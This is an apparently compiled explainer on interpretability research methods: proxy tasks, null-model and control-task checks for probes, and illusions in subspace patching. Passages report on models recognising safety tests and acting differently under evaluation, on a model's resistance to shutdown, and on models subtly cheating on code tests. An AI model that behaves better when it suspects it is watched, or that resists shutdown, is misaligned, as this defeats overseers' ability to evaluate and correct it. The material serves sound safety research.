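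Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that test awareness explained at least part of the low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that it isn't the main cause, because the model's behaviour also improved on tests it had no way to recognise, which looked exactly like situations it could meet in real use. Both could be right, since Apollo claimed only that awareness might be part of the explanation.

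The Google DeepMind team was struck by how crude the successful method was. It required little understanding of how Sonnet 4.5 worked. Researchers had spent years on sparse autoencoders, partly hoping to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one, but the autoencoders did no better than a direction computed from the difference between two prompts.

However, Lindsey's team started the experiment without a proxy task. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of relying on them during the research. Google DeepMind replies that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn something up. Most people have neither advantage. That may be a good reason for beginners to use proxy tasks, but it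 means the best example of pragmatic interpretability is only weak evidence for the procedure.

### When ordinary training is enough

Sonnet 4.5's test awareness would have been hard to fix with better training data, because realistic tests are very hard to write. For instance, models can recognise text that another language model produced, which rules out most of the easy ways to make them.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has a more general rule for choosing problems. If a fault is easy to provoke and easy to spot in the model's behavior, ordinary training will usually beat interpretability. Developers who have inputs that trigger the fault and a way to tell good outputs from bad can train the model to behave better without knowing why it behaved badly.

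The available evidence mostly supports his view. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 is another example. Potts (2025) notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people spotted the problem in the model's behaviour and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as anyone outside the company knows, neither step required finding a circuit.

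Marks expects interpretability to help where developers lack either the data or the ability to judge it. Suppose every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one comes from another. A classifier can get a perfect score by learning to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Marks and his colleagues created a similar problem by training a classifier on short professional biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and it learned to detect gender. They identified the concepts the classifier was using, removed the irrelevant ones, and got an accurate classifier of professions without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

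Other faults are hard to judge even with plentiful data. A model that writes code might cheat on its tests too subtly for a reviewer to notice, while its activations still carry the information that it has cheated. In the hardest case, two models behave identically on every input anyone can think to try, but one would do harm given a real opportunity. A difference inside the models may then be the only evidence, but nobody could easily check whether an interpretability method had picked out the harmful model unless researchers had planted the difference themselves.

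The rule also gives beginners a reason to doubt some popular projects. Building a vector that makes a model flatter users less may be a good exercise, but ordinary training already handles that problem well.

### What counts as interpretability

Marks and Nanda both want useful research, but they define interpretability differently. Marks counts a technique as interpretability only if it relies on a person understanding something about the model's internal computation. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind defines the two words in "mechanistic interpretability" separately. Work is "mechanistic" if it uses the model's internals, and it is "interpretability" if it tries to understand or explain behaviour. The team used to do only work that met both conditions, but now does work that meets either.

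The table applies these definitions to five projects. The entries for Marks are inferred from his definition and examples, since he hasn't classified each project himself.

| Project | Interpretability, for Marks? | Mechanistic interpretability, for Google DeepMind? | Within the team's new scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the John and Mary circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness | Probably | No, because the aim was control | Yes |
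| Using a probe only as an alarm for misuse | No | No | Yes |
| Reading Gemini's written reasoning to explain its resistance to shutdown | No | No, because it didn't use internals | Yes |
| Collecting better examples to train away flattery | No | No | No |

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is hard to classify. Marks suggests using interpretability to suppress a model's suspicion that a situation is a trap, which is very close to what Lindsey's team did in that experiment. The Google DeepMind researchers classify the experiment as a use of a model's internals that isn't interpretability.

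They consider the question unimportant, and they may be right for someone choosing a project. It matters more for judging whether the field has succeeded. If the experiment counts as interpretability, the field helped assess the safety of a leading model. If not, it shows that a simple trick did as well as the field's most elaborate methods.

### Judging research by what people can do with it

In 2026 Orgad and colleagues proposed a broader criterion than safety. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made and that serves a purpose outside interpretability. For instance, a developer might remove harmful training examples, or a doctor might decide when to overrule a diagnosis.

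They grade work on how concrete the proposed action is and how well someone has tested it. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They also give low scores to the circuit research of Wang and colleagues, although they call such exploratory work essential. Anthropic's use of internal activations in its audit of Claude scores high on both. So regardless of what Google DeepMind calls it, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a success for interpretability by their standard.

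Their most useful demand is for better comparisons. Researchers often compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call grading on a curve. They want comparisons with prompting and ordinary training, and checks that the result holds on other models and doesn't damage unrelated abilities. They also want explanations that their intended readers can use. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

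A useful action may work for a different reason from the one its inventors give, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment illustrates. Orgad and colleagues partly address this by also asking whether an explanation correctly identifies the components that cause a behaviour, but researchers still need a way to check that explanation.

### The case for curiosity and complete understanding

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) in reply to Nanda's team. He tells a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a very practical invention. Galileo used their glass to improve the telescope, showed the Venetian senators distant ships, and got his salary doubled. In Bau's telling, Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky for no practical reason and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI has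 brought a similar moment, since people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

Bau doesn't consider safety the most important purpose of interpretability research. He would put more effort into helping people learn from AI. He recommends a paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Orgad and colleagues report that grandmasters could learn these concepts.

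A commenter on the announcement argued for curiosity more forcefully, saying that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They might never have started if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that this may be right, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. But the team argues that researchers already find this work the most attractive, so an extra person would probably do more good elsewhere. That claim is plausible but hard to check. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and Wiblin puts the whole field at hundreds of people. But the review's list of names includes the philosopher David Chalmers,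 so the category's boundaries are loose.

Stories about Galileo also leave out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. And Galileo had a question in mind. A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been thinking about the major scientific debates of his time, and Bau agreed, revising the story to mention Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. This brings Bau closer to Nanda, who also wants curiosity to start somewhere promising, though they still disagree about what should happen after two weeks without a result.

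Another objection is that a proxy can stop matching the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every deliberate deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace the proxy when it does.

That advice depends on someone noticing that the proxy has failed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in which the company declined to publish full results from one of its older sets of tests. The model had often said that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without saying so. The company no longer trusted the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies. The proxy's failure was visible because the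 model mentioned being tested. If it hadn't, the tests might have kept producing reassuring scores. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier ones, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Some critics worry that researchers will neglect understanding in favour of metrics, even if the proxies are good. Interpretability takes extra effort, and a researcher who has to beat simpler methods on a practical task may drop work that teaches her something but doesn't improve her score. The Google DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding, for example by asking someone to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. This answers only part of the worry, because people can often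 make such predictions without looking inside the model, and tools for reading activations gave no advantage in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. Researchers judged only on prediction might learn very little about mechanisms.

Complete reverse-engineering could also rule out deception in a model, which partial methods can't do, because a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. The Google DeepMind researchers don't claim to have a substitute for that guarantee. They say that complete understanding looks far out of reach, that they can do useful work without it, and that ambitious projects should have to prove themselves on the same practical tasks as everything else. A defender of ambitious work could fairly object to the last point,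 since a half-finished explanation of a network might be no use for any task and still be on the way to a complete one. But researchers would still need a way to tell such an explanation from one that won't lead to a complete one.

### Critics who doubt the whole field

Some people thought the team's change of direction didn't go far enough. One long-standing critic, who had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021, said the disappointment was entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few admired researchers. Even if the critic was right about complete reverse-engineering, the smaller uses of interpretability could still be worthwhile.

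A few months earlier, Christopher Potts of Stanford had tried to answer the common doubts, including the worry that a faithful explanation of a very complex system will itself be too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good reason to try, but the obstacles that Nanda's team lists, such as overlapping features and components that compensate for one another, remain even when researchers can see and change every part of a network.

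Others say that AI advances through engineering and scale, and that interpretability has contributed little. Potts points to the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for a competing type of language model. He also points to researchers who studied the limits of an early method for keeping track of word order and found better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. He doubts that making the old method bigger would have been enough. He calls this work interpretability "in a broad sense", and that breadth weakens his reply, because a sceptic can accept the example as good engineering analysis and still doubt research on circuits or features.

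Potts considers safety the hardest objection to answer. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story to point to, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on people trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. Sonnet 4.5, released the next month, is the sort of case he had in mind, since a behavioural test had become unreliable and access to the model's internals helped to show it. But interpretability helped to measure a problem there, and Potts was hoping for a case in which it also helped to fix one.

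### What to decide before choosing a project

A newcomer has to decide what she wants to use her result for, because that determines which methods she has to beat and what would count as failure. Suppose she is interested in why chatbots flatter people. If she wants a less flattering chatbot, she should first try a better prompt and some ordinary training, and she may never need interpretability. If she wants to know whether the model agrees with a user while representing internally that the user is wrong, she may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone, so she has a reason to look inside. She then needs a prediction that would fail if her explanation were false.

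She might be curious about how a model produces flattery, and choose a small one because she can study it in detail. That is a legitimate goal, but Google DeepMind doesn't consider models like GPT-2 small generally useful to study, since their quirks may not carry over to the latest systems. Much of the material for beginners uses these models. They are fine for practice, but a project on one needs a stronger argument if its purpose is safety.

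She also has to decide when to stop. The team often recommends that people early in their careers choose a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then ask whether the task still makes sense. She can change the task as she learns more, but if she changes it after every disappointing result, she will eventually find one on which her method looks good. She should therefore write down beforehand what result would make her give up.

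## Finding sentiment in an untrained network: the dead salmon test

A beginner can pick a sensible question, decide in advance when to stop, and still find something that isn't there. A famous demonstration of this is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling.

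The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The researchers tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels differed between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest. They counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, chance alone produces about eight false positives on average. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives tend to clump and look like an active brain region. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the threshold to 0.25.

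Bennett told Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that he wanted to push the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics to stop. In a longer version of the paper, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted the brain-imaging studies that five journals published in 2008 and found that 25–40% had made no correction, depending on the journal. Many of these relied on a strict-looking threshold and ignored very small clusters. But simulations had shown that one such rule, p below 0.005 and at least ten voxels together, produces "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

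### An untrained network that seems to read reviews

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did a similar test on a language model. They gave BERT's architecture random weights, so the network had never learned anything, and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe trained on the activations also seemed to detect sentiment.

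A student who didn't know the weights were random could have reported either result as evidence that BERT understands opinions. The two results are misleading for different reasons, and the usual fix for the correlations doesn't work for the probe.

### Thirty discoveries by chance

Suppose the student checks 50 components in each of BERT's 12 layers for a correlation with sentiment, for a total of 600 tests. Even if no component has anything to do with sentiment, she should expect about 30 of them (600 × 0.05) to reach p below 0.05. If she plots the five strongest correlations, the figure will probably look convincing.

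The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 600 ≈ 0.00008

This keeps the chance of even one false positive among the 600 tests at 5% or less. Méloux and colleagues don't expect their correlations to remain significant after this correction. It can be too strict when the tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring voxels and probably for neighbouring layers, so she may discard real effects. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of her reported findings that are false. She sorts the 600 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one where the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/600, and keeps that result and all those before it.

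The researcher can also split the data. Bennett and colleagues allow a lenient threshold for choosing candidates on one half if she tests them on the other. Splitting also keeps her from overestimating the correlation. If she picks a component for its high correlation and then reports that same correlation, the number is too high, because she has selected for noise that happened to raise it along with any real effect.

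All of this depends on her counting every test she ran, including the ones she never wrote up. If she also tried three ways of averaging over words and two sets of reviews, she may have run 3,600 tests.

### Why the probe's accuracy is real

Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove the probe result, because the probe really can predict sentiment. An untrained BERT gives each word its own random list of numbers, and it gives "dreadful" the same list every time. The random layers scramble these numbers but don't erase them, so the average of the activations over a sentence still depends on which words the sentence contains. A probe trained on enough labelled reviews can learn which patterns go with words like "dreadful", and it will do better than chance on new reviews too.

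So the probe has learned something about sentiment from the labels, using information about words that the random weights preserved, and the network has contributed very little. This differs from the salmon case because nothing about the photographs reached the fish's brain, whereas the text of the reviews reaches every layer of the network. With 300,000 sentences instead of 300, some of the correlations might therefore remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

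Testing on new reviews is still essential. BERT's activations contain 768 numbers at each position, and a linear probe on that many numbers can almost always separate 300 sentences perfectly, even with labels assigned by coin toss. Accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the probe has found sentiment.

### Running the same analysis on a null model

A null model is a system that lacks the mechanism the researcher is looking for. She analyses it in exactly the same way as the real one and asks whether the real one does better. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a test. Let B be the number of null models. Then

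p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 20 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/21, or about 0.19. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them for p to fall below 0.05.

They tried this on a trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, which is the comparison a beginner would probably make. No layer did statistically better than 20 random networks, although the later layers came closer. The test didn't reject every finding. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, the middle layers beat the random networks, but the others didn't.

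Testing each of 12 layers this way takes at least 239 null models, because a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for p to about 0.004. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes less compute, because it is a single test and 20 null models are enough.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, as Méloux and colleagues did when they probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. They kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers that the model assigns to each word before the first layer) and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings already held some geographical information, but by the final layers, probes predicted location much better from the trained model than from the 20 partly random ones. Because all the models had the same embeddings, the difference must come from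 the trained layers.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, shuffled labels | Everything except the link between text and label | The activations predict the label better than chance |
| Random vectors instead of activations | The typical size and spread of the numbers | The activations carry some information about the text |
| Fully random network | The architecture and the text | Training made the property easier to read |
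| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the model learned about single words | The trained layers add something |
| Partly trained network | What the model learned early | Later training adds something |

The untrained BERT would pass the tests in the first two rows, since its activations carry information about the text. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses the test in the second row, comparing BERT with random vectors that contain no linguistic information, so its probe's advantage over those vectors can't show that BERT's training mattered. Among the networks with random weights, those that keep more of the trained model are usually harder to beat, and beating them supports a more specific claim.

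Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random. This helps test claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons. But it doesn't help test an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotation and score just as well as before.

These tests are cheap. Nobody has to retrain the model, and some null models need only one extra run over the data.

### Giving the probe a meaningless task

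Another way to find out how much of the work the probe is doing is to give it a task that the network can't have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. If "dog" drew the label for adverbs, it kept that label in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

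selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26. The real task alone would have made the probes look equally good. Dropout, a popular way to stop networks from memorising, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

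*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its new probe scored 74.5% on the random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A high control score doesn't come entirely from the probe, because a model that represents each word distinctly makes even random labels easy to learn.

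Selectivity is therefore better for spotting a suspicious probe than for ranking good ones. It also works best when the control matches the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves that shortcut available to the control probe. In the main analysis, all 50 real probes still did better than their controls.

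A probe may be able to predict sentiment just from the words in the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text, not the model's activations. If a classifier like that predicts sentiment as well as the probe does, the student has no evidence that the network adds anything.

### Information that is present but unused

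Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help the models with this task. They then probed the models for tense on new sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present.

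A probe identified tense with 82.2% accuracy from one simple model, which adds up the numbers for the words in a sentence. With the same kind of model trained on ordinary pairs, accuracy was 82.4%, and guessing would have given 50%. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a related comparison, starting from random embeddings instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%.

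These models are small by current standards, but the same argument applies to larger ones. A large language model learns a lot about text in general, and a probe can find much of it in the activations whether or not it affects the model's answer. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as patching or ablation.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's false findings into four kinds of failure. The chance correlations belong to one of these, estimation error, in which the researcher has too little data for the number of things she is estimating. Collecting more data and correcting for the number of tests both help.

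Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. If a network represented sentiment in a way that no straight line through activation space could capture, every linear probe would do badly, however many reviews it was trained on. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how much error remains with the best explanation they found, so that readers can tell whether it was the right kind of explanation to look for.

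An explanation is non-identifiable when other, incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, two groups of components might each be enough to produce the network's sentiment label for a review, so a circuit containing either group would pass the usual tests. Testing more sentences won't show which explanation is right, though a new kind of experiment might. Until then, the researcher should report every explanation that fits the evidence, not just the one her method happened to return.

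The researcher who probed the untrained BERT measured whether a classifier could predict sentiment from the activations, but claimed that the network computes sentiment. She can fix this by rewriting the claim to match what she measured, or by doing an experiment that tests the stronger claim.

Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability is the root cause of most of these problems. This explains competing circuits well but their opening example less well. The correlations in that example fail because of noise, and the probe's result is misleading only if someone overstates it. One could call this non-identifiability too, because the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network computes sentiment or merely passes the words along, but then almost any overstatement would count.

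They also apply their standard to researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness, as Google DeepMind's team now does. A practical benchmark can also produce false findings if nobody compares the method with a null model. RMU, the forgetting technique that worked equally well with a random direction, is an example. But they exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A beginner who is trying things out for a few days doesn't need 20 random networks until she starts to believe what she has found.

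### A checklist for a first probe

These checks would have caught both errors in the film-review example.

1. Before training the probe, write down the claim, the layers to test, the measure of success and the result that would count as failure. For example: "On new reviews, the best layer will beat the best layer of all 20 random networks by at least three points."
2. Set aside some reviews and don't look at them. Use the rest to choose the layer and tune the probe, and keep reviews of the same film on one side of the split.
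3. Count every test, including the abandoned ones, and correct for the total.
4. Train a simple classifier on the text alone, with as much tuning as the probe gets.
5. Repeat the whole analysis on at least 20 networks with random weights. If the claim is about what the layers add, keep the trained embeddings.
6. Start with a linear probe and train it on random labels as well. If there is an obvious shortcut, such as review length, design the labels so that the control can use it too.
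7. Intervene on the network before claiming that it uses the information.
8. Say in the write-up which alternatives the controls ruled out and which they didn't.

If researchers don't fix a threshold in advance, they can weaken their claim to fit a disappointing result. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small network that tracks brackets. One required the explanation's predictions to match the network's almost exactly. The explanation missed that threshold by a factor of 1.74, a result that might have passed for a close match if no threshold had been set.

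McCann, an independent researcher working alone, also concedes that the explanation was bound to pass the other three tests when applied to the network it came from. The thresholds were too easy to meet, and setting them in advance didn't help. Before choosing a threshold, a beginner should therefore find out what a wrong explanation would score, which she can do by running the same test on random networks.

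### When a random network is the wrong comparison

An untrained network can be a misleadingly strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word representations. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from the trained layer and 96.3% from the untrained network. Judged by this comparison alone, the trained layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

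But despite equal accuracy, the probe's selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. The untrained network had preserved the identity of each word so well that the probe could memorise which words are usually nouns. The trained layer made words harder to recognise, so the probe had to rely more on something else, probably the part of speech itself. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones once the probe had fewer examples to learn from, since memorising a vocabulary takes more examples than learning a general rule.

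So BERT may still represent sentiment, even though this probe, on sentence averages, didn't provide good evidence that it does. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the same point about failed probes in general. A failure means a linear classifier couldn't read the property at one place in the network, but the property may still be present in another form or at another layer.

A trained network can beat random networks by using a shortcut, as in the X-ray example, where the classifier detected the hospital instead of the disease. If most negative reviews in a dataset are of horror films, a trained network that represents genre would beat every random network at predicting sentiment.

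## An intervention that works for the wrong reason: subspace patching

When a probe finds information in a network, researchers usually intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses it. But the intervention may change an activation in a way that no input would, and the network may then give the predicted answer through a route it doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this happens in real language models and called it an "illusion". Several inventors of the method they criticised replied that the finding was real but that "illusion" was the wrong word.

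### Patching along one direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole activation. If features are directions, that is too coarse, because one activation holds many features at once. In subspace patching, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction (or a few directions) and leaves the rest alone. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction, b the activation on the base input, and s the activation on the source input, from which she copies. Then

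patched activation = b + (s·v − b·v) × v

where s·v is how far the source activation extends along v.

Researchers can't try every direction, so they often use training to find one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the direction v until patching along it makes the model answer as if the feature had its source value.

The patch has an effect only if the two inputs differ along v and a change along v can alter the output. But v can meet both conditions by being a mixture of two directions, one that carries the information and another that matters for the answer. A successful patch can therefore make it seem that a single direction does both.

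### A network with three hidden units

Nanda devised a tiny network to show how this works. It takes a number x and returns the same number. Its three hidden values and its output are

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The third unit holds a copy of x and alone determines the output. The first also holds a copy of x, but it has no effect on the output. The second could change the output a great deal, but it is 0 for every input.

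With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two units equally. The source's projection onto v is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 × v = (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden values. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5.

| Patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
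|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction changes the output exactly as intended for any pair of inputs. More test data therefore wouldn't reveal that the signal normally goes through the third unit, which the patch didn't touch.

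Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect. They call the second unit's direction dormant, because it can have an effect but is normally inactive. When a researcher patches along a mix of the two, the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction determines the size of the change, and some of that change is along the dormant direction. The change along the dormant direction is largest when the two are mixed equally.

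The table contains two warning signs. No input can produce (3, 2, 1), since the second unit is always 0. Patching one direction also had a larger effect than patching both of the units it is made from.

### The order of the names in GPT-2

Researchers call the John and Mary task indirect object identification, because the right answer is the person who receives the drink. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small tracks where the repeated name appeared. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that mostly means "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", and name-mover heads in later layers then copy the other name.

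Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries this signal. They patched between pairs of prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Mary and John" at the start. The right answer to both is Mary, so the patch can't succeed by copying the answer across. If it reverses the signal about order, the model should ignore Mary and predict John.

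They used DAS to train one direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They trained another inside the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position in the text separately. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. It also has many disconnected directions. It computes 3,072 numbers, which a matrix then reduces to 768, so changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

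The table shows how much each patch reduced, on average, the model's margin in favour of Mary. At 100% the two names score equally, and above that John scores higher.

| Patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

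The MLP direction behaves like the mixed direction in the small network. It loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident of the right answer. Every direction in the residual stream directly affects some later component, so for that column the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it had no direct effect on three name-mover heads. Removing the disconnected part of the residual stream direction made little difference.

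The residual-stream direction also passed tests that didn't rely on the final answer. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it is close to the direction to which the name-mover heads' attention is most sensitive. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

In another experiment, the researchers made a copy of the MLP with random weights, trained a direction on the copy's activations, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the margin even more than the original direction had. The effect therefore seems to depend on the MLP's position between heads that send a signal and heads that receive it, and very little on what the MLP has learned.

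### Changing a fact without finding it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to make GPT-2 XL, a larger model, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along one trained direction in an MLP often worked. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

This bears on ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix. Earlier researchers were puzzled that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, none of these interventions raised the probability of the false answer by even 0.001. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact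 was stored in that layer. This is no criticism of ROME as a tool, because an edit is allowed to create a new route.

They recommend that anyone who has trained a direction remove its disconnected part, patch again, and check whether activations vary along what is left. They also advise working in the residual stream where possible, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. The researcher should also find out which components write to the direction and which depend on it.

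### The reply from the inventors of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that everyone would accept. They apply the main check to the third unit of the small network, which is the true route. The output depends only on how far the hidden values extend along (0, 2, 1), so they split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. Because most of the effect is lost, the true route would count as an illusion under this check.

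That number depends on whether the connected part is rescaled. The formula for subspace patching needs a vector of length 1, and the connected part is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it and that this makes the discrepancy larger. In this example, rescaling removes the discrepancy. The rescaled vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives exactly 5. But the equal mix of the first two units has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes the check too. With a single output, the check can't distinguish the true route from the false one, with or without rescaling.

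Their general argument still holds. Activations vary with the input in many ways, and later layers ignore some of that variation. A network can represent a real feature partly along the ignored dimensions, so a direction can have a large disconnected part and still be one that the network uses. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in layer 8 will be common, but they regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should find. This is a strong objection to relying on the first check alone, but it doesn't account for the results of the whole-MLP patch or the experiment with random weights.

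The rest of the reply is about how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Wu and colleagues judge a direction by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. For the MLP direction this was 4.2%, though GPT-2 gets about 91% of these sentences right without a patch. Wu and colleagues had seen about 85% in their earlier work on a model called Alpaca. They therefore consider 4.2% a failure to find anything and see no illusion to explain.

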